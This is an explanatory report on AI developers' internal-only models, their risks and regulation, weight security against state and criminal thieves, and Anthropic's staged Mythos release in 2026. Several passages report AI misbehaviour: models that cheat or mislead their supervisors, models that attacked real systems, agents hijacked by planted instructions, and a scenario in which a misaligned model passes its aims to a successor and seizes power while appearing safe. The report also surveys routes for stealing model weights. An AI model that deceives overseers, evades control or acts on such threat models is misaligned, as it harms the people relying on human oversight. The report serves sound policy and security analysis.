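Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, gives the clearest public example of a strong model used only internally, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, longer autonomous tasks, and producing training data. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release Model 2.

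Anthropic tested the model on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from its own research and engineering that staff had already solved. The model has to find the underlying cause of each problem. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model handles easier work.

| Model | CoBench score | Problems diagnosed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
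| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 246 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 226 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 282 |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | At least 85% | 382 |

Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor by only about 20 problems, and the gap may be partly chance. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by nearly three times as many. On Anthropic's index of general ability, however, Model 2 led by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz equates this lead to about a month of progress and guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a full set of general skills.

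A developer has most reason to keep a model to itself when the model is much better at AI research but only slightly better at everything else. Customers would pay little extra for such a model, and rivals could gain a lot from it. Anthropic began selling Fable 5.1 about two and a half weeks after the report, so any general advantage Model 2 had may not have lasted long.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of these. This explanation fits the model's small gain in general ability. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too specialised, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors to sell. Heavy daily use of Model 2 shows that it had become more than an experiment, but Anthropic could have trained it as one and then found it useful.

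Lü sees the disclosure, made two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus, as a message to investors that the company was still at the frontier. A model can help a company in this way without being sold. But in the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", and described several of its own safety failures. Those are unusual things to advertise, even for a company whose reputation rests partly on candour about risk.

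Model 2's value to Anthropic depends on how much it speeds up research, which the company isn't sure about. Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research considerably faster but had not doubled the pace, and it treats a doubling as a warning sign. It said it was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

The earlier evidence was also thin. In its February report, Anthropic based its case about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR wrote that on the original evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, though it also considered later evidence. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options.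 Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate *a*, the speed-up for the developer, and have even less evidence about *b*, the speed-up that rivals would get.

### Employees who doubt that their models can be sold

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the same strategy as Big Technology, but for safety reasons. They proposed keeping the most capable models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Mills, whose report draws on more than two dozen sources, found that many people at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. Sources told her that these models are hard to control and sometimes cheat or mislead the people supervising them. Some insiders expected a technical solution, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

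Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic did not dispute that employees had these doubts. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training in order to improve security.

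The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common the view is among thousands of employees. The most worried employees are probably also the most willing to talk to a reporter. But many employees own shares in their company and would lose money if it never sold its best models, which makes their doubts more credible. The story also appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the public offering.

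### How an unsold model can do harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that testing a model just before launch is too late. Before then, thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. METR recommends forecasting dangerous abilities before training and testing for them before widespread internal use, much as laboratories secure a dangerous virus from the day they start working on it.

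Models in internal use often have fewer safeguards and more power than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which companies use for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, and employees may be able to change its instructions. A customer's chatbot normally can't do any of this on the developer's servers. In its risk report, Anthropic considers several kinds of misalignment more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's use of its models than through customers' use.

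Weaker safeguards meant for employees can also reach people outside the company. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters that stop Anthropic's models from giving dangerous biological information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the risk report. According to Lü, the setting affected about 50,000 outside contractors and also turned off the logging that would normally have revealed the mistake. A later review found no evidence of misuse, and paying customers had the filters throughout.

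Customers, independent researchers and competitors often find faults in a released model that its developer missed, but they can't do this with a model they have never used. After reviewing its test records, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, one of them involving an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic still hadn't fully explained what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether these were the only incidents, or which of them it had disclosed to the people affected.

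Internal-only use also concentrates power. If one company has a much better research assistant than anyone else, it can widen its lead while a few executives decide what the assistant works on. Kwon and Casper point out that these decisions also determine which models the public gets later. Altman's objection to hoarding applies even if the company's leaders mean well, because nobody outside could stop them if they changed their minds or made a serious mistake.

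Anthropic held a review before using Model 2 internally, and first gave the model to parts of the company with tighter controls. Mowshowitz welcomed these precautions, but noted that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. A longer review would have delayed internal use, which the company wanted to begin.

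### Delaying sales but not internal use

A developer can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it every day. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that this may make the world less safe.

1. A company uses a model to automate much of its AI research, and that model helps to build a more capable successor.
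2. If the first model has bad aims, or secretly serves a few people, it can pass those aims on to the successor.
3. The successor might seize power only after it goes on sale, but by then it may be too capable to stop, or too good at appearing safe.
4. Safety measures therefore need to come before the first model starts doing the research, and a delay in selling the successor comes too late.

Delaying sales also widens the gap between the models the company uses and those everyone else knows about. If research runs at s times its ordinary speed and the company uses each model for D months before selling it, the gap is about s × D months of ordinary progress. With a six-month delay, the gap is nine months if AI makes research 50% faster and 18 months if it makes research three times as fast. Governments and independent safety researchers would be studying increasingly outdated models.

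The post recommends that companies delay general release only if they also slow down development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests releasing them publicly before using them for that research. This is the opposite of Big Technology's advice, and a company that followed it would give up the whole commercial advantage of being the only user.

There is also a good case for delaying release, some of which the post accepts. Delay keeps the model from attackers and slows rivals that would use it in their own research or distil it. The post considers helping rivals perhaps the biggest drawback of a public release. A misaligned model would also have to be more capable to take control from inside one company than if millions of people were using it. And a company that gets used to delaying sales may later agree to delay internal use as well.

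The post responds that public use teaches society about new risks and lets a wider range of defenders prepare, and that regular releases avoid sudden jumps in ability. It applies this argument to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February 2026, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training.

The evidence since then favours some delay in that case, because vetted defenders had months to look for flaws before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at hacking. AI had also not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, so the gap was growing slowly. The AI Futures argument will be much stronger for a model that can do most of a research team's work, because a few months of secret use could produce several generations of models that nobody outside the company had examined.

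### Which laws cover internal use

Most AI laws impose their main duties on developers when a model reaches customers. Kwon and Casper examined how three laws and one federal bill treat models that never reach customers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duties for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Assess serious risks throughout the model's life and report serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when the model goes on the market |
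| California's SB 53 | In force | Assess risks before extensive internal use, send the state confidential summaries every quarter, and report incidents within 15 days | "Extensive" has no definition, and nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Nearly the same, but developers must also register and report incidents within 72 hours | The same gaps, with no whistleblower protection |
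| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill from September 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it | Hand over code, data and weights on request | The ban on breaking the rules applies only when a model leaves the company |

The European law is the hardest to interpret. It applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use within the EU. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think using a model to speed up commercial AI development shouldn't count as scientific research. The law would probably also cover a developer that builds its model into an internal tool. Even then, the developer would have to give regulators only a general description of its safety procedures, unless it sold the model or had a serious incident.

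California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to somebody else, so internal use of Model 2 wouldn't trigger one. Heavy use by Anthropic's staff would probably count as extensive, in which case the company would have to assess the risks and send the state a confidential summary. The public learned about the model because Anthropic chose to publish far more than it had to, as Mowshowitz notes.

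An assessment of an internal model can also become outdated. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on the company's code and connect it to more systems every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to disclose. Publicly released models change too, but customers who have built software on them want stable versions, and a new version is an obvious time for a new assessment.

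Regulators also have trouble asking about a model they don't know exists. The federal bill would let them demand the weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. New York's register will identify the large developers, but not their internal models. California protects employees who report serious risks, but this helps only if someone notices a problem and is willing to risk their career to report it. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, US government inspectors work on site and can see the monitoring data as it comes in.

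Developers could fill some of these gaps themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that they report specific information about internal models, particularly those used for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, safety testing and running the company's core systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests using internal auditors who report directly to the board. It argues that outside checks largely miss the period before a model's release, citing work by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Internal auditors could see much more than a regulator reading a quarterly summary, but they would still work for the company.

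AI Futures worries that laws like California's SB 53 could make matters worse by delaying sales while internal use continues. SB 53 partly avoids this because it requires a risk assessment before extensive internal use as well as before a sale. But a developer has to publish a report, and face the scrutiny that follows, only when it sells the model. This gives a developer that is already unsure about selling another reason to keep the model internal.

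## Protecting the weights from theft

Whether a developer sells access to a model or reserves it for internal use, the weights stay private only if nobody steals them. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but neither could count on stopping a determined state.

### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a widely used scale of five security levels, each matched to a class of attackers grouped by skill and resources. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

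| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the developer has to do | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Use standard commercial security and control who can open sensitive files | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Keep the weights only on servers, encrypt them in transit, log sensitive actions, bring in outside testers | No set number |
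| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Reduce the number of people with access, and make them use software that resists copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the weights, limit in hardware how fast data can leave, and encrypt the weights even while chips are using them | 4 |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Cut the weights off from every outside network, supervise everyone who enters, and use only extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

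The most capable states can run more than 100 routine operations a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a few targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these top-priority operations to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND's specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of standard good practice. They disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against the attackers they are meant to stop.

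The researchers also list 38 routes to the weights, in nine families. Attackers can exploit software flaws, steal login details, break the system that checks logins, or bypass it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Some routes, such as distillation, are specific to AI. Attackers can also eavesdrop on networks or on the signals that equipment gives off, enter buildings, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or blackmail employees. Eight of the 38 routes are realistic only for states, so a company that has prepared for criminals may not have considered them.

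Strong defenses against one family of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the hardware that holds the weights, since the weights are far larger than the model's replies. A 2,000-token reply takes up about 8 kilobytes, while a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a machine could still deliver about 125 replies a second, but a thief would need 12 days to copy the weights, which might give the developer time to notice. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this idea. Some considered it extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. A thief could shorten the 12 days by compressing the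 weights, and the limit could obstruct a training run that spans several sites, which has to move far more data than a chatbot does.

### Where the leading developers stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest security level. The next public estimate came in May 2025 in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group preparing for that level, and guessed from a personal impression of working with the companies that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind.

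The latest estimate is from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Reuters couldn't independently verify the story.

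Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outside reviewers could have missed some of the company's defences or weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report, which described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protection. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

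If both estimates are roughly right, the leading developers moved from the end of SL2 to about SL3 in a year and a half. The remaining two levels are much harder to reach because they require different buildings, different chips and a different way of working.

### What the companies promise, and what they exclude

Safety policies base a model's protection on how dangerous it is. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that tracks these policies, compared three of them before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

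Anthropic's policy defined a standard called ASL-3, which the company said it had met. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the standard covers less. It did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or by about ten other groups with similar resources. It also did not cover insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

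AI Lab Watch considers the exception for insiders dubious. The exception probably covers many people, and an outsider who takes over an insider's computer effectively becomes an insider. Anthropic added the exception at the last minute, and AI Lab Watch presumes, without offering direct evidence, that the company couldn't meet the earlier version of its standard. Readers of the policy have disagreed about how many people the exception covers. The number could be small if it covers only employees with permission to handle the weights, or in the hundreds if it covers everyone who could get physical or digital access to the machines, including some people at the cloud companies that host the models.

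Anthropic also promised that a future standard, ASL-4, would protect the weights from theft by states, but left the details for later. In its February 2026 risk report, it still listed controls against theft among its ASL-3 protections, as part of its defence against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. For that purpose, stopping ordinary criminals helps considerably, even if states can still steal the weights.

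Google DeepMind recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, reserving SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Such a model would be among the most valuable targets in the world, but SL4 is meant to stop only the routine operations of a leading state. DeepMind also stressed that these levels were recommendations.

OpenAI's "High" standard listed sensible measures but didn't specify which attackers they should stop, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had met it. AI Lab Watch thought the measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had not yet written a stricter standard for more dangerous models. All three companies also allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor didn't adopt similar ones.

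### The record of known thefts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. RAND counts one leak of a top model, and arguably two. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model followed in January 2024. Meta had already given the files to selected researchers, and Mistral to early customers, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's own systems.

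Outsiders reached AI companies' restricted models or code twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and used models without permission. The Next Web reported that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but that nobody took weights or entered the core network. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI during a security test and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

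The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen weights, since they would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom. It is only weak evidence that states have not. A state could use a stolen model in secret for years, and the developer might never notice because the original files would still be in place. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

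### Why better models are harder to protect

A more capable model is worth more to steal. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state with plenty of chips would have had little reason to spend $1 billion stealing either. Leading systems now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a model that could automate AI research would be worth far more than its training cost. Each theft also costs a state less than the $1 billion total suggests, because it can reuse the same tools and staff against many targets.

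Thiergart argues that a state with an equally good model would still want to break into a rival developer's systems to sabotage its training or corrupt its data. If AI is speeding up AI research by then, a delay of a few weeks might decide who stays ahead. A short lead therefore gives rivals less reason to copy the weights, but it may give them more reason to sabotage the developer.

Attackers also have better tools. Only three people carried out the break-in at OpenAI, using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious users' operations, including cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

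Better tools also make RAND's scale less reliable, because it defines each level by the attackers it stops. RAND based the SL3 measures on what criminal gangs could do in 2024. A gang with a strong open-weight model may now be able to find flaws that once required a state's resources, so a company that has kept the same defences since 2024 may no longer meet SL3.

More people and programs need to work with a model when it is valuable. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that a company must limit access to a few dozen people at most to protect its weights, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A company can reduce the conflict between security and access by letting researchers send instructions to the model through software that never reveals the weights. This works for many experiments, but not for work that changes how the model runs.

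AI agents now do some of this work too. By February 2026 Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. An attacker might take over such an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, or the agent might act against its developer's wishes. Thiergart recommends treating models as a new kind of insider. Hugging Face described the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system," as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. An agent with those skills inside a developer's own network would start much closer to the weights than an outside attacker would.

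### How the number of copies changes the risk

A developer can keep an internal model at a few sites. To sell access to millions of people it needs many more chips, often in data centres that belong to other companies, and each of them needs a copy of the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a year and that the sites are independent. As with the laboratories that might leak vetted downloads, the chance of at least one theft from n sites is

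1 − 0.99ⁿ

The overall risk is about 5% with five sites and about 40% with fifty. The next table also shows the overall risk if better security cuts the risk at each site to 0.2%.

| Number of sites | Yearly chance of theft at 1% a site | Yearly chance of theft at 0.2% a site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.5% |

If fifty sites hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of theft, closing all but five reduces the overall risk more than making every site five times safer. Doing both reduces the overall chance of theft from about 40% to 1%.

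Real sites aren't independent, because they often run the same software, buy from the same suppliers and share administrators, so a single flaw can open all of them. Suppose half of each site's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share, and half from its own weaknesses. The chance of theft from at least one of fifty sites is then about 23%. This is lower than 40% because the shared flaw exposes many sites in the same year, and the thief needs only one. But closing sites can't bring the total below the 0.5% that comes from the shared flaw. To reduce that, the developer would have to find and fix the flaw.

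Attackers also look for the weakest site. If 49 sites each had a risk of 0.5% and one had a risk of 10%, the chance of theft would be 30%, compared with 22% without the weak site. A company short of capacity, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, may have less time to inspect the data centres it rents. Strong demand may therefore increase the risk at each site as well as the number of sites.

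The risk of theft depends on how many places give an attacker access to readable weights, which can be far fewer than the number of buildings that store them. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, so a technician who steals a disk can't read them. RAND's specialists agreed overwhelmingly that this was the best next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024. With good enough chips, a company could serve customers from fifty data centres without making the weights easy to steal at each one.

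The developer also only has to protect the weights while they are worth stealing. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, a later theft would add little danger from misuse such as hacking. The fifty sites in the first example have a 22% chance of losing the weights in those six months, compared with 40% over a full year.

### How capability helps the defenders

A better model can also look for flaws in its own developer's systems. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and others predicted that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complex, but said AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They called this the "defenders' window," according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

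The leading developers can use their strongest models to secure their own code months before anyone else has an equally good one. This advantage shrinks if a developer sells access to the model early or if a state has already stolen it.

AI helps less against bribery, burglary and tampered hardware. It can screen login records for odd behaviour, but it can't speed up the construction of a shielded room. AI Lab Watch therefore suggests that companies start now on the security work that AI won't speed up much, and leave some of the rest for better models to do. More capable AI probably helps defenders most against criminals who rely on software flaws, and least against states, which can use all nine families of attack.

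Bigger models also take longer to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight, a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need over a month to copy the whole model.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. A $1 billion budget for a top state operation would equal less than 1% of the cash, investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September 2026. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe, and that governments should require them to do more. But no finished SL5 data centre is for sale, even to a rich company.

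### What SL5 would require

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their SL5 standard in March 2026, with help from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The draft covers the measures that take longest to prepare.

The weights would stay in "weight enclaves," small groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would sit inside a single site, and the research network around it would have no connection to the internet. Workers would enter through double doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The rooms would block radio signals and normally have no windows. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it could run next to the weights.

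A physical limit would stop large amounts of data from leaving an enclave, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. This could prevent training one model across distant data centres, because they exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative alternative, letting the sites work separately and moving updates between them once a day.

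Today's AI chips aren't secure enough either. In Nvidia's Blackwell line, some protections depend on the computer's main processor, but the AI chip should be able to protect itself. Commercial chipmakers also don't claim that their chips can stop physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a developer has to tell its suppliers what it needs long before it has a model that needs this much protection.

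Staffing may be harder than construction. Thiergart says that many of the industry's technical workers aren't US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that keeping researchers from knowing about each other's work would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers want to live beside a data centre in the desert. The draft standard proposes private vetting in five grades, but it leaves open whether a company could vet people well enough without government help.

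The isolated network in the standard is for developing, training and internally using models, and it has no connection to customers. RAND also wrote that developers would need more research before they could serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether this would be possible at all. A developer that wanted SL5 soon might therefore have to keep its best model internal and sell an older one at a lower level of security.

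### Whether state-proof security would stop a company's research

Some safety researchers argue that a company that insisted on state-proof security would have to halt its frontier training for months or years. "State-proof" here usually means that even a top-priority effort by a country such as China would have only a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years.

AI Lab Watch says that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, though this is an impression from talking to security specialists, not a costed plan. If so, a company that refused to train another frontier model until it reached SL5 would have to wait a long time. It could avoid most of the wait by continuing to train while it built the secure sites, but it would risk theft in the meantime. The SL5 Task Force supports preparing early so that, starting in 2028 or 2029,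 developers can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

That might be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and they consider the main case for SL5 to be a company close to automating AI research. If OpenAI meets its target and the security work takes until 2029, its most valuable models would have weaker defences for about a year.

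The cost would continue after the switch, because research would be slower. The developer of the invented model from earlier would lose $4.3 billion by keeping it off the market for six months. Suppose SL5 also slowed the developer's research by 20%, losing 1.2 months of progress in that time, and each month of lead is worth $1 billion. SL5 would then cost the developer about $5.5 billion over six months, not counting buildings or guards.

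Suppose SL5 cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. SL5 would then reduce expected losses by $22 billion, but only $2 billion of that would be the developer's, so a purely commercial developer would stay at the lower level if SL5 cost more than $2 billion. The developer's loss from a theft by a state could be even smaller, because a foreign army that uses a stolen model in secret doesn't take its customers.

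A halt would be worse for the company than a slowdown. Free open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a company that stopped frontier training for six months while others continued at the same pace could easily fall behind them, leaving it with secure weights that few people would still want to steal.

AI Lab Watch concludes that companies won't adopt SL5 unless their competitors do too. They can't easily make a deal among themselves, because a company has no good way to prove how secure it is, and publishing the details would help attackers. Government inspectors could check a company's security without publishing the details. Thiergart suggests that governments could also offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a high security level.

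### When the ideas leak and the weights don't

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to research insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It identifies 44 ways an insight could leak.

Stolen insights can save a rival a lot of computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of insights could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing. It would still need chips, data and skilled people, whereas stolen weights would give it a finished model immediately. But it could also use the insights to train later models.

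Research insights are also harder to guard than weights. An important method may take up only a few lines of code, so limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't prevent its theft. Researchers discuss such methods in meetings, write them in shared documents and remember them when they change jobs. The specialists who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered leaks through people highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, since an employee might say too much at a conference. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. The people who broke into OpenAI in September 2026 reached the kind of private code that contains such insights.

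The main defence is to give each person only the information they need for their work. At the lower levels this means classifying documents, separating networks and watching for insiders, which an ordinary company can do without much disruption. At the top two levels it could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to interfere with daily work more than protecting the weights does, because a company can't lock up what its researchers know the way it can lock up files.

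A developer could protect its weights more strongly than its insights, for example at level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights. This would make sense if the main danger were an attacker, such as a criminal gang, that wants a working model immediately and couldn't train one. It would do much less against a state with its own AI companies, which could steal the insights and train a similar model.

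## Staged release in practice, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't stop customers from misusing the model, so a developer that sells access also has to decide whom to serve and what to block. The best-documented case is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models in 2026. The company used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, offered it only to vetted organisations for nine more weeks, and then released a filtered successor, Fable 5, for general sale. Three days later, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in response to a government order.

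| Date in 2026 | Step | Who outside Anthropic had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using Mythos Preview | Almost nobody |
| 7 April | Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands the programme | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5, restricted release of Mythos 5 | Any customer for Fable 5, existing partners for Mythos 5 |
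| 12 June | US export order, worldwide shutdown of both models | Nobody |
| 26 June | The government partly reopens Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Any customer for Fable 5, approved US organisations for Mythos 5 |

### The first restriction

Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before. Later tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write attacks that used them, without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, gives these skills as the main reason for withholding it from general sale. The report notes that the company's main safety policy, the Responsible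 Scaling Policy, didn't require withholding the model, and it rates the catastrophic risks from the model as low.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

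Anthropic expected other developers, including some that might be less careful, to reach the same ability soon, and it wanted defenders to fix their software first. It had no plans to sell Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell other models of that class once it had filters that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new filters on a weaker Opus model before relying on them.

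After using up $100 million in free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 10,000-token document with a 2,000-token reply costs 50 cents, so the credits would cover 200 million such requests. Split evenly among the first 50 organisations, the credits would come to about $2 million each.

### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

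By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic's update that day, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each step from finding flaws to fixing them covered far fewer flaws than the one before.

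| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 had not gone through the checks because maintainers asked to see them directly. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the reported flaws, partly because the project was young and they normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

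Nearly five months after the launch, the total had risen to 26,153 suspected flaws of all severities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

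In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data, and that Mythos wasn't better than other models at finding flaws. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results, or with AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the numbers.

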